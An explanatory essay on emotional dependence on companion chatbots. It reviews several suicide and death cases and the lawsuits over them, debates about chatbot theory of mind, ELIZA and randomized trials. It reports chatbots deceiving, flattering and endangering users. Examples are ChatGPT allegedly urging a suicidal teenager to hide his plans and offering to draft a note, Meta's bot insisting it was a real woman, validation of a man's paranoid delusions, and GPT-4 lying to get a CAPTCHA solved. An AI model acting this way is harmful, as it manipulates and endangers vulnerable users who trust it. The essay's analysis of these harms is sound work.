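The detectors failed completely on the two rarest behaviours, saying that one no longer needs to talk to other people and compulsively returning to the chatbot. The researchers had only six examples of the two behaviours combined. Both might be easier to detect outside the conversation text. For example, an app's records could show that a user had opened it eleven times in one night, and her sister could notice that she had stopped answering the phone.

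## What do the documented cases show?

Sewell Setzer's mother and Adam Raine's parents learned only after their sons had died what the boys had been telling chatbots. Most of what the public knows about such conversations comes from lawsuits or from relatives who showed them to a newspaper.

In five of the best-documented cases, there are many allegations and a good deal of evidence, but no court has heard both sides and reached a finding about what caused anyone's death. The allegations appear in legal complaints written by lawyers who want to win. Chat logs are evidence, but whoever quotes them chooses the excerpts.

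### Pierre and Eliza

In March 2023, the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported the death of a man it called Pierre, a health researcher in his thirties with two young children. He had become extremely anxious about climate change and withdrawn from his family. He talked intensively for six weeks to Eliza, a chatbot on the companion app Chai, and then took his own life.

In the excerpts the newspaper published, the chatbot claimed that Pierre loved it more than he loved his wife. Street notes that it also appeared to encourage his suicidal thoughts. His widow said, "Without Eliza, he would still be here."

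Chai's founders said they had added a feature that directs at-risk users to help. One of them told *Vice* that the company itself had tuned the underlying model to be more emotional, fun and engaging. No court appears to have examined the case, and the full conversation isn't public.

Pierre's attachment is an example of step 4 in Street's argument, but step 1 may have been very weak. Eliza ran on a version of GPT-J, a small model from 2021, and even the much larger GPT-3.5 could fail a theory-of-mind test involving a transparent bag of popcorn. Eliza's replies discussed his death, but a model can do that just by continuing a dark conversation in the same tone. If step 1 was weak, Pierre became attached to a chatbot that inferred his mental state poorly.

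### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, had been struggling with his mental health, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). He talked to several chatbots on Character.AI, including, for months, "Dany", which played a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, describes his exchanges with Dany as an emotional and sexual relationship in CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*. Setzer died by suicide in February 2024.

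*The New York Times* reported that when Sewell wrote openly about killing himself, the chatbot stayed in character and told him not to talk like that. Movieguide's *Google, Character.AI to Settle Wrongful Death Suit* quotes a later exchange in which he asked what the chatbot would say if he came home right now, and it urged him to do so.

Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024. She alleged that they had engineered her son's "harmful dependency" on the product, and had neither offered help nor told his parents when he wrote about suicide. Character.AI argued that the right to free speech protected its chatbot's output. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to accept that defence at such an early stage and let most of the claims proceed. Her ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true.

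In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle this suit and several others, so no jury weighed the evidence. The terms are secret, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the two sides 90 days, until April, to finalise the deal or reopen the case.

The chatbot seems to have recognised an open statement about suicide and missed a veiled one. Promising to come home is ordinary in a love story, and the reply suited the character the chatbot was playing. Someone who remembered Sewell's earlier messages would have had reason to worry, but it is unclear whether the model still had access to them. Role-play makes step 1 harder in general, because the chatbot has to infer how a person feels from lines he may be writing for a character.

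### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine was 16 and lived in California with his parents and siblings. He did his schoolwork online from home, which left him more isolated than most teenagers, according to a commentary in the Taipei Times (2025). But the Oman Observer reported that his grades had improved and that he went to the gym with his older brother almost every night.

He started using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024, and by late autumn he was telling it about his anxiety. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, written for his parents, puts his use at a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 and more than 300 a day by April. By spring he was spending nearly four hours a day on it, according to BOOM's *A Deadly Companion*. He died by suicide on 11 April.

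The complaint quotes many of the conversations, and some of ChatGPT's early replies seem perceptive. When Adam wrote that his dog and his grandmother had died and that he felt nothing, ChatGPT explained that numbness can be the brain's way of protecting itself after a loss, and offered to talk about what he was going through. A school counsellor might have begun the same way, but would probably have phoned his parents soon afterwards.

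Later replies were much worse. Adam said he felt close only to ChatGPT and his brother. ChatGPT answered that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", but that it had seen everything and was still his friend. When Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT asked him not to leave it out. The complaint also alleges that it gave him information about methods and offered to draft a suicide note.

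His parents blame the product's design. They allege that in May 2024 OpenAI dropped a rule that ChatGPT should refuse to discuss self-harm. The new instructions, they say, were to help users "feel heard and understood", never end the conversation, and not encourage self-harm. That comes close to writing step 3 into the instructions. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, feeling heard accounted for most of a warm chatbot's advantage over a formal one. The same feeling might keep someone talking to a chatbot when he urgently needs to talk to a person.

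OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Its position appears in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) and *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. The two sides disagree on almost every important point:

| Question | The family's allegation | OpenAI's answer |
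|---|---|---|
| Did ChatGPT direct him to help? | It kept him talking and urged him to hide his plans | It directed him to seek help more than 100 times |
| Did it separate him from people? | It displaced his family and friends | He told it that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted |
| What was his earlier history? | He began as a hopeful student who wanted help with homework | He had had recurring suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT |
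| Who was at fault? | OpenAI, through deliberate design choices | At least in part Adam, for not heeding warnings, and others who didn't respond to his distress |

The first row may be consistent, since more than 100 referrals could appear in the same chat history as the replies that the complaint quotes. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* quotes a blog post in which OpenAI acknowledged that its safety training can degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

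The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else". Adam's father, Matthew Raine (2025), told a Senate committee that the family had not known Adam was suicidal. Adam's mother is a social worker and therapist, which suggests that his risk of suicide was hard for others to recognize.

According to the complaint, as reported by Tech Policy Press, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The complaint also counts 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. The second figure doesn't show how many of ChatGPT's messages were harmful, because a message that gives the number of a suicide hotline also mentions suicide.

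Of the five cases, this one fits Street's argument best, because every step appears in the excerpts. It is also the clearest example of a chatbot that inferred the user's state correctly but responded wrongly. The flags came from a separate monitoring system, but the chatbot's own replies also fit Adam's state. In their final conversation it told him, "I know what you're asking". Inferring his feelings more skillfully would hardly have helped unless the system had also been trained to respond by involving other people.

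The excerpts may still give a distorted picture. *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI says they need more context and has given a court more of the chats under seal. *The Washington Post* charted the growth in Adam's use from an analysis that the family's lawyers supplied (Currier, 2025). The complaint links the steep rise in his use to OpenAI loosening its rules in February 2025, but a deepening crisis could also have made him write more.

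In February 2026, a judge combined the Raines' suit with eleven others over the Raines' objection (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen suits, and lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August, Ethan Schulman, the judge now in charge, was still approving a team to lead the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). The litigation could last for years.

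### Thongbue Wongbandue and Meta's "Big sis Billie"

Thongbue Wongbandue was 76, lived in New Jersey, and had been cognitively impaired since a stroke. In August 2025, Reuters reported that he had exchanged flirtatious messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot that Meta created. The exchange was only about a thousand words long.

The chatbot repeatedly told him it was a real woman, invited him to visit and gave him an address in New York. One evening in March 2025 he hurried out to catch a train, though his family tried to stop him. He fell on the way and died of his injuries three days later.

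His family gave the transcript to Reuters as a warning to others. They objected above all that a chatbot could claim to be real and invite someone to meet it. Meta declined to comment on the death or to explain why its chatbots could tell users they were real people. A notice at the top of the chat labeled the messages as AI-generated, but the first few replies pushed it off the screen. The transcript is strong evidence of what the chatbot wrote. The public record still consists mainly of the transcript and the Reuters investigation, and it includes no court finding.

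This case fits Street's argument least well. Wongbandue didn't spend months confiding in the chatbot, and his death was an accident. The chatbot responded to his interest in romance but missed what mattered most, his confusion, which his family could see at once. The harm came through his belief that a woman was waiting for him, which he held partly because the chatbot had assured him she was. A far less perceptive system could have made the same false claim.

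### Stein-Erik Soelberg and Suzanne Adams

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. He had talked to ChatGPT for months and posted hours of video of the conversations on social media, so some of the evidence was public before anyone sued.

The estates of Adams and Soelberg have each sued OpenAI. Soelberg's estate alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that his mother was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. When Adams's estate sued, OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and said it would review the filings and keep improving how ChatGPT responds to signs of distress.

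The suit over Adams's death is one of the twelve that the California judge combined in February. Soelberg's estate sued separately in federal court. The state case concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing of Adams, and the federal case whether it contributed to her son's suicide (Daily Journal, 2026). In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause the federal case until the state courts had finished, but he did not rule on ChatGPT's role in either death.

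If the allegations are accurate, ChatGPT and Soelberg reinforced a false belief through their messages to each other, which is the loop that Dohnány and colleagues describe. ChatGPT must have tracked what he believed in order to agree with it. But passing the chocolate test also requires a child to keep Maxi's belief separate from where the chocolate really is. A chatbot that treats a user's suspicion as fact fails to make that distinction, at least in what it writes. From outside, we can't tell whether the model misread Soelberg by failing to recognize that his belief was false, or recognized it and responded wrongly by agreeing anyway.

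Other suits also concern violence. A woman has sued OpenAI over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A more recent complaint, described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, alleges that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then helped her plan his murder. As models get better at inferring what people intend, companies may find it harder to argue that they couldn't have known, although a model's inference isn't the same as a company's knowledge.

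### Eight states sue OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had done so in June. The eight states are seeking financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

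The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it wasn't. They also cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI tries to make users dependent (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from sharing it with parents or friends (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026), which closely resembles what the Raines allege.

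The states coordinated their filings, share the same outside lawyers, and used long identical passages, so the eight lawsuits are not eight independent investigations. Because the main charge is deception about safety, a state might win without proving why any particular person died.

OpenAI responded that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that no system can be perfect, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and all the incidents in the complaints may predate it. The states doubt that the current version is any less dangerous. The watchdog group Common Sense Media reported in October that some of the protections didn't work as intended.

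In their petition to coordinate the California cases, the plaintiffs' lawyers accuse OpenAI of giving ChatGPT mannerisms "calibrated to convey human-like empathy". A few pages later they object that it lacks empathy and cannot recognise a crisis. These complaints suggest different defects and are hard to reconcile, though they could both be true of different conversations, or of the same one if ChatGPT sounded understanding but missed the danger. The excerpts from Adam's chats support the first complaint much better than the second.

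Austin Gordon's death led to another lawsuit, and his chats show how much a chatbot's manner can change. On Valentine's Day 2024, he told ChatGPT that he loved it, just to see what it would say. It replied that it appreciated him too. 404 Media reports that by 2025, ChatGPT was replying "I love you too." In between, OpenAI had released GPT-4o, which users found sycophantic. Gordon had also talked to ChatGPT a great deal by then, so the new model may not fully explain the change.

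### How common is such harm?

A chat log in which a chatbot urges a suicidal boy to hide his plans is evidence of a serious failure, whether or not the reply changed what he did. It can't show how often such failures happen or how often they lead to a death.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is more than a million people a week, WKBW reports. OpenAI's separate estimate for emotional attachment is also 0.15%. The suicide estimate shows that very many people in danger talk to ChatGPT, but not that ChatGPT caused the danger.

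Some users would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect. The World Health Organization puts the worldwide rate at roughly nine deaths per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would die by suicide every year, though the true number depends on their ages and countries. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the risk by 1%, it would cause or prevent about 720 deaths a year. A few dozen lawsuits could arise in either case, so they don't establish whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the risk overall.

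Lawsuits also cover only cases of alleged harm. Someone who decided to live after talking to a chatbot has no reason to sue and may never tell anyone. The 3% of Replika users who credited the app with helping to keep them from suicide wouldn't appear in court records.

Reviews of published research don't solve this problem if that research is mostly cases and one-off surveys. Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions*, describes a paper in *JMIR Mental Health* that links extensive chatbot use to addiction-like attachment, worse psychiatric symptoms and suicidal acts. The paper also notes possible benefits, such as short-term relief from loneliness. The article's full headline says chatbots "appear to be causing" serious harm, which is a stronger claim than saying the two are linked.

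### What would have happened without the chatbot?

Pierre's widow was certain that he would have lived if he had never talked to Eliza. She knew him far better than any researcher did, but nobody could observe how those six weeks would have gone without Eliza. He was already in despair about the climate, and he might have recovered, found a worse influence online, or confided in his wife.

Laura Reiley's daughter Sophie confided in ChatGPT before she died. Reiley told WKBW that the family "won't and can't know" whether Sophie would have been more inclined to confide in a person without ChatGPT. The same uncertainty applies to all these cases, including that of the companion user who described suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to a therapist.

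Under California law, a company can generally be held liable for a death if its defective product was a substantial factor, even if there were other causes. A jury could therefore accept that Adam Raine had been suicidal for years and still hold OpenAI partly responsible.

To find out which chatbot replies are dangerous, researchers would have to compare complete conversations from people who died with those from people in similar distress who survived. Logs from the deaths alone are not enough, because in hindsight almost any exchange before a death can look like a turning point, including a boy's promise to come home. OpenAI and other chatbot companies hold most of the records needed for this comparison.

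## Does the harm come from the model's understanding or from the user's belief in it?

Pierre grew attached to a chatbot that ran on a small, early model and probably inferred little about how he felt. Adam Raine talked to one that often described his feelings accurately. If people can bond with either kind of chatbot, its skill at inferring feelings may matter less than Street's argument suggests. Users may respond to their belief that the chatbot understands them, whether or not it does. Or a kind reply at any hour may be enough, even if the chatbot lacks that skill and the user doesn't believe it understands them.

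These explanations predict different things about more capable models:

| Explanation | If models get better at inferring feelings | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model infers the user's state accurately | Harm rises, even if the tone stays the same | People bond just as strongly with a system that infers nothing |
| The user believes that it understands | Harm rises only if the improvement makes the belief more convincing | People who are sure it has no mind bond just as strongly |
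| Warmth and constant availability suffice | Harm stays the same | Two equally warm and available systems produce very different bonds |

All three could be partly right, and most experiments change several of these things at once. De Freitas and colleagues' caring chatbot relieved loneliness far more than a formal one running on the same model, but telling a model to be caring may also make it use more of what it infers about the user. Kirk and colleagues' warmer chatbots also claimed to have feelings, which invites people to believe in them. It helps to look at a system that had almost none of the skill.

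### What ELIZA's users confided

Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explained how the program worked in the hope that its magic would crumble. It built a reply in four steps:

1. It scanned the typed sentence for keywords, each of which had a priority, and kept the most important one.
2. It matched the sentence to a template for that keyword. In "I am very unhappy these days", the template would pick out "I am" and treat the rest as a block of text.
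3. It put the block into a stock frame, such as "How long have you been very unhappy these days?"
4. If it found no keyword, it printed a general remark or brought back something from earlier in the conversation.

ELIZA had a rule that turned "I am X" into "How long have you been X?", whatever X meant. Weizenbaum compared this to a foreigner who understands only the words "I am" but wants to seem sympathetic.

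ELIZA could have handled Hanna's message about the soup quite well. It would have ignored the sentence about the soup and the one with the word "silly", because neither contains a keyword in the 1966 script, and could have answered "You say you still cook for two". Hanna might well have told it why. But ELIZA would not have inferred that anyone was missing. Weizenbaum hoped that a later version could build up a picture of the person typing. If someone said he wasn't married and later mentioned his wife, it might infer that he was widowed or divorced.

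People confided in Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot ELIZA even though it didn't understand them. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) quotes his recollection that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months and knew it was a machine, typed a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, users still felt a sense of intimacy after he explained that the program didn't understand them.

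So a listener doesn't have to be accurate for people to confide in it. Warmth doesn't explain ELIZA very well either. It replied in capital letters on a shared computer, and its kindest line was something like "I am sorry to hear you are depressed". But it answered every message and asked the user to say more.

Weizenbaum thought that users of his program, ELIZA, read understanding into its replies. He had it imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can pretend to know nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose. He wrote that this assumption helps the speaker keep a "sense of being heard and understood".

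The evidence from ELIZA is thin. It consists mostly of Weizenbaum's stories about short sessions, and nobody recorded whether any user came to harm. The secretary may also have wanted privacy because her boss was watching her type, as anyone writing a diary might. The famous sample conversation is unreliable too, since the Eliza Archaeology project found a 1965 version with different lines, which suggests that Weizenbaum tidied it up before publication.

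A system this simple may also struggle to keep people interested. According to Freire and colleagues, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever argue that the impression of talking to someone quickly disappears with ELIZA but survives with a modern language model. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) cites a study in which 118 people talked to Mitsuku, an older and largely scripted chatbot, seven times over three weeks. Over time they liked it less and told it less, and they didn't come to see it as a friend.

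Capability may therefore matter more for maintaining a bond than for starting one. But the capability that matters could simply be staying coherent rather than inferring feelings. Adding memory to the chatbot in Kirk and colleagues' trial hardly changed how much people liked it.

### Street's argument about mutual theory of mind

Mutual theory of mind is a situation in which each party attributes mental states to the other, including beliefs about itself. Street uses the idea to connect the model's skill with the user's belief. Applied to Hanna, the argument has four premises:

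1. The model infers that Hanna is sad, and its reply shows this.
2. Hanna concludes that the chatbot knows she is sad.
3. Only something with mental states can know that she is sad, so she has already granted it a mind.
4. Because she has granted it a mind, she bonds with it more deeply.

Models can often do what the first premise requires, at least on tests. But Hanna could reach the same conclusion even if the program lacked this ability. If she typed that she was depressed and ELIZA replied that it was sorry to hear she was depressed, it would seem to know how she felt, although it had only repeated her own word.

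There is some experimental evidence that a real difference in a model's ability can change how understood users feel. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had 68 people make burgers in a computer game with a partner that ran on GPT-4o mini. Everyone played both with and without the partner's theory-of-mind component, which inferred what the player was doing and adjusted the partner's actions. The component didn't significantly improve the team's performance, but people felt better understood when it was on. They judged this mostly by what the partner did, and tended to overlook its messages because reading and sending them took effort in a fast game. However, understanding what a teammate needs in a cooking game is very different from understanding grief.

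The third premise is the weakest, because "know" can mean very little. People say a satnav "thinks" they are in the river. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that we can often usefully predict a chess program's next move by saying it "wants" to protect its queen, without taking a view on its inner life. Psychologists also distinguish seeing agency in something, such as the ability to plan, from seeing experience in it, such as the ability to feel pain. Hanna could think the chatbot has registered her sadness without thinking it cares.

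*The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review in which users consistently attributed beliefs, intentions and goals to systems that they acknowledged didn't have them. Taken literally, these attributions contradict what the users acknowledged, but they make more sense if the users were describing how the systems behaved or responding out of social habit.

Street could answer that people hold the belief without noticing it. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, gives the example of a user who sincerely denies that a chatbot is conscious but feels guilty after insulting it. Researchers could test for such hidden attitudes by measuring reaction times, but according to Peters, studies of whether people see chatbots as conscious have so far relied only on what people say.

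If people can respond socially to a machine without believing it has a mind, the fourth premise can't be a complete explanation. Weizenbaum's secretary, for example, wanted privacy with a program she had watched him write. Belief still seems to strengthen the response, since people find the same reply more supportive when they think a human wrote it. Peters similarly suggests that users may not always need to think a companion chatbot is conscious to benefit from it, but that they can feel loved by it more easily if they think it can love.

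Street describes one way a model's skill could deepen a bond, but people can form bonds without that skill. Street presents the role of mutual theory of mind as a question for research.

The argument also leaves out half of mutual theory of mind. *Expedient Assistance and Consequential Misunderstanding* (2024) describes a full version in which the AI must also represent what the user thinks of it, and each side can correct its picture of the other. This could protect people, because a chatbot could tell Hanna that she was overestimating it. It would have to notice first, though, and trust was a weak point for most leading models in Yadav and colleagues' test.

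### How many people think a chatbot has experiences?

Street cites a 2023 survey by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming in which 67% of 300 Americans attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT. That 67% could include people who thought it barely possible that ChatGPT was conscious.

Experts are much more doubtful. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Freire and colleagues asked AI researchers and the public the same questions. They defined subjective experience as experiencing the world from a single point of view, including perceiving things and feeling pleasure or pain. The median AI researcher saw a 1% chance that AI systems with subjective experience existed in 2024 and a 25% chance that they would exist by 2034.

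Other surveys measure whether people believe AI can think, understand or care, which is different from believing it is conscious. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey, 36% of companion users, or about one in ten adult internet users, agreed that AI "cares about my well-being". In *Do AI Companions Understand?*, McStay and Bakir (2026) surveyed 1,009 British teenagers who used AI companions and found that most believed the systems could think or understand.

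Peters lists ten attitudes that could lead someone to say "my chatbot is conscious". Someone might say it to show loyalty to a Replika forum, to enjoy a story, or because it seems safer to treat a possibly conscious thing well. Others sincerely believe it, a few so rigidly that the belief resembles a delusion. Companies can also imply it without believing it. Replika's makers advertise an "empathetic friend", but state on a help page that Replika isn't sentient. Researchers can't distinguish these groups with a survey that records only whether people agree with the sentence, although a user enjoying a story is presumably at much less risk than one who has left a marriage for a chatbot.

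Even in the documented cases, it is hard to establish what users believed. Peters argues that Pierre, who offered to sacrifice himself if the chatbot Eliza would save humanity, must at some level have thought it could make and keep a promise. That seems right, but it is much less clear what Pierre believed about Eliza's feelings.

Colombatto and Fleming also found that people who used ChatGPT more were more likely to see consciousness in it. Using it often evidently doesn't remove that impression for everyone, though people who see a mind in ChatGPT may also choose to use it more.

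The cues that make users believe a chatbot understands them have little to do with how accurately it infers feelings. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which people's sense that a chatbot was conscious depended less on how much it seemed to know than on whether it reflected on itself and expressed emotion, though the same cue made some people more inclined to see consciousness and others less. According to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, remarks such as "I might be wrong" and references to a personal history also strengthen the impression of consciousness. A developer could therefore strengthen users' belief in a chatbot's understanding without improving its theory of mind. But expressing emotion also does much to make a chatbot seem warm, so it is hard to change the belief and the warmth separately.

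### Three weeks with Replika or word games

If belief matters, people who see more of a mind in a chatbot should be more affected by it. Guingrich and Graziano tested this by randomly assigning 183 American adults to chat with Replika or play *New York Times* word games for at least ten minutes a day. After 21 days, among the 155 people who completed the study, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or reported effects on their relationships. The Replika users wanted company and support more than the word-game players did after one week and after two, by about half a point on a five-point scale, but the difference was gone by the end.

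The researchers also asked participants how much they thought Replika or the games could feel, plan and be conscious, and how human they seemed. People who began the study wanting company saw more of a mind in Replika, but lonelier people didn't. Those who saw more of a mind in it reported that it had affected their social lives more.

Guingrich and Graziano used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the link between wanting company and reporting a social effect ran through anthropomorphism:

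1. Each extra point of wanting company went with 0.54 points more anthropomorphism.
2. Each extra point of anthropomorphism went with 0.30 points more reported effect.
3. Multiplying the two gives 0.54 × 0.30 = 0.16 points through anthropomorphism.
4. The total link was 0.29 points, so anthropomorphism accounted for a little over half of it.

The 95% confidence interval for the 0.16 ran from 0.03 to 0.33, so the true figure could be close to zero or twice as large. The analysis also measured only how far an answer was from "neutral", so it counted helpful and harmful effects alike. When the researchers looked at the direction, they found that people who saw more of a mind in Replika reported better effects on their relationships, with a strong correlation (0.71 by the last day). Their scores on the separate social health questionnaire didn't show this pattern. The abstract says the mechanism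 "may be cause for concern", but these participants mostly thought Replika had done them good.

Nobody assigned people to see a mind in Replika, so the link between seeing one and reporting social effects may not be causal. Someone who enjoys an app may rate it as both more human and more helpful. Some players also attributed mental qualities to word games, and each extra point on that rating went with 0.31 points more reported social effect, almost exactly the same as for Replika. Seeing a mind in Wordle is unlikely to change anyone's friendships, so some people probably give higher ratings to everything. However, people who wanted company saw more of a mind in Replika but not in the games.

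Four weeks after the study, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up question about whether they had carried on. In the Replika group, 14 (22%) had kept using the app after the study, and six were still using it at four weeks. In the word-game group, 40 (62%) had kept playing, and 26 were still playing at four weeks. This is good evidence that ten minutes a day with a companion doesn't lead most people to form a habit. It is weaker evidence about emotional dependence, because the six who stayed with Replika could include someone who needed it, and because the participants hadn't sought out a companion themselves.

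### When a chatbot understands too little

The worry so far has been that models understand people too well, or seem to, but a model can also do harm by misunderstanding them. Street gives the example of an assistant that mistakes a user's complaints about her boss for a wish to resign and sends a resignation email.

A companion chatbot that partly understands a user may be more dangerous than one that makes obvious mistakes. Suppose Hanna writes one night that she feels calm at last and has given her late husband's dog to a neighbour. A chatbot that tracks her mood would record an improvement and might congratulate her. Her sister, who knows how much she loves the dog, would fear for her and drive over. To respond well, the chatbot would have to compare the message with what Hanna had said over several months and consider why a grieving person might suddenly be calm. Sewell Setzer's chatbot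 apparently made a similar mistake about what he meant when he wrote about coming home.

If harm comes from a model failing to recognise a danger or a user's long-term interests, a more capable model could be safer. But Adam Raine's case suggests that better inference doesn't guarantee a better reply. Street also cites evidence that models give less accurate answers to people who seem less knowledgeable, so a correct inference about a user can leave her worse informed. The skill that would help a model recognise danger can also help it deceive people. In one test, GPT-4 got a person to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have a visual impairment. Better theory of mind could therefore reduce the harm from missed danger while increasing the harm from manipulation, and neither effect depends on the user believing that the chatbot has a mind.

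### An experiment that could separate the explanations

To measure how much accurate inference contributes to the harm, researchers would need to vary it while keeping the chatbot equally warm and available. They could give everyone the same friendly chatbot for two months and attach a private note to each message describing what the user seems to feel. A model would write the notes after reading the participant's own conversation for half the group and someone else's conversation for the other half.

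Participants would privately record their feelings before each chat, so that the researchers could check that the replies fit one group better. Other people would rate the warmth of the replies without seeing the messages that prompted them. The researchers could also vary belief by telling half of each group that the chatbot keeps track of how they feel, and the other half that it doesn't. At the end, the researchers would measure what participants had disclosed, how much they missed the chatbot when it was gone, and how often they had seen their friends.

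If accurate inference causes the harm, people with matching notes should become more dependent regardless of what the researchers told them. If users' belief in the model's understanding causes it, dependence should vary with what the researchers told them, not with the notes. If warmth and availability are enough, all four groups should become about equally dependent, and more so than a further group with a cold chatbot.

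Zhang, Wang and colleagues' burger game comes closest to testing this question, because the researchers switched a model's theory of mind on and off. But they were studying teamwork, so the experiment can't show whether a model makes people emotionally dependent by accurately inferring their mental states.

A trial with a companion would be harder to run. The chatbot could still infer a user's feelings from her messages, so a mismatched note might only make its understanding less accurate, not remove it. Replies that miss the point also feel cold, even when gently worded, so users might not find the two versions equally warm. The trial would also need roughly 1,570 people with each kind of note to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, about the size of the effect on loneliness in Zhao and colleagues' trial. Finding out whether belief changes the effect of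 accurate inference by that much would take about four times as many people.

The experiment also poses an ethical problem, because half the participants would be confiding in a chatbot that the researchers had deliberately given false information about them. The researchers would have to exclude people at risk of suicide and use a separate system with accurate information to monitor every conversation for signs of danger.

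## What can reduce the risk while keeping the benefit?

Developers have begun training models to respond differently to emotional attachment, companies have changed their apps, and governments have passed laws, all before any experiment has separated the effects of the model's understanding from those of the user's belief in it. If people benefit mainly from feeling heard, the best safeguards would preserve that feeling and change whatever makes a chatbot hard to leave.

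### Training a model to set boundaries

Suppose Hanna writes that she would rather talk to the chatbot than to her sister. A model trained on people's approval might reply that it treasures their evenings together too. To change this, a developer describes the replies it wants, gathers conversations in which the problem comes up, and trains the model to give replies that fit the description. In an example OpenAI published in October 2025, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. ChatGPT answers that it is glad, but that it is there to add to what people give the user, not to replace it.

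OpenAI reported that automated scoring found an updated version of GPT-5 met the company's standard in 97% of difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version. Clinicians who compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o found 42% fewer undesirable replies, a much smaller improvement, even though users had found GPT-4o sycophantic. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so the standard is too imprecise to support a figure as exact as 97%.

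Outside tests had less favorable results. For INTIMA, a public benchmark from 2025, researchers at the AI company Hugging Face wrote 368 prompts based on Reddit posts by users of companion chatbots. The researchers tested models from four developers, and all the models encouraged companionship more often than they set boundaries. Companies have since released newer models, so neither set of scores describes the chatbots of late 2026.

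Both tests also score replies, while dependence develops in a person over weeks. A model could give Hanna a perfect answer about her sister and still be the first thing she opens every night. Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial provides better evidence for this kind of training. People missed the chatbots less when they were less relationship-seeking, and their emotional health was no worse at the end. People also found those versions less engaging, so the drawbacks fall partly on the company.

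Experts disagree about which chatbot features to remove. *Emotional Reliance on AI* (Cheong, Chen and colleagues) describes a workshop where thirteen researchers sorted features into ones to keep, ones to turn off and ones they weren't sure about. They marked only a few as clear risks, notably human-like self-presentation and sycophancy. Some wanted developers to curb even these, while others thought users should be free to choose an emotionally responsive chatbot. *Tool or Companion* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) argues that conversational AI should primarily be a tool that supports human relationships.

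Pointing a user towards other people is difficult to do well. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT repeatedly directed Adam Raine to seek help. A stock suggestion to talk to someone you trust is easy to ignore, and may feel dismissive to a person who has just said she has nobody. Offering to help Hanna write to her sister about Thursday's dinner would probably work better, but the chatbot would need information about her family.

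### Reminders and time limits

A reminder that the user is talking to a machine is easy to add, and it can correct someone who has simply mistaken the chatbot for a person. It wasn't enough for Thongbue Wongbandue, whose chatbot kept insisting that it was a real woman. A reminder is unlikely to help if the chatbot's own messages contradict it.

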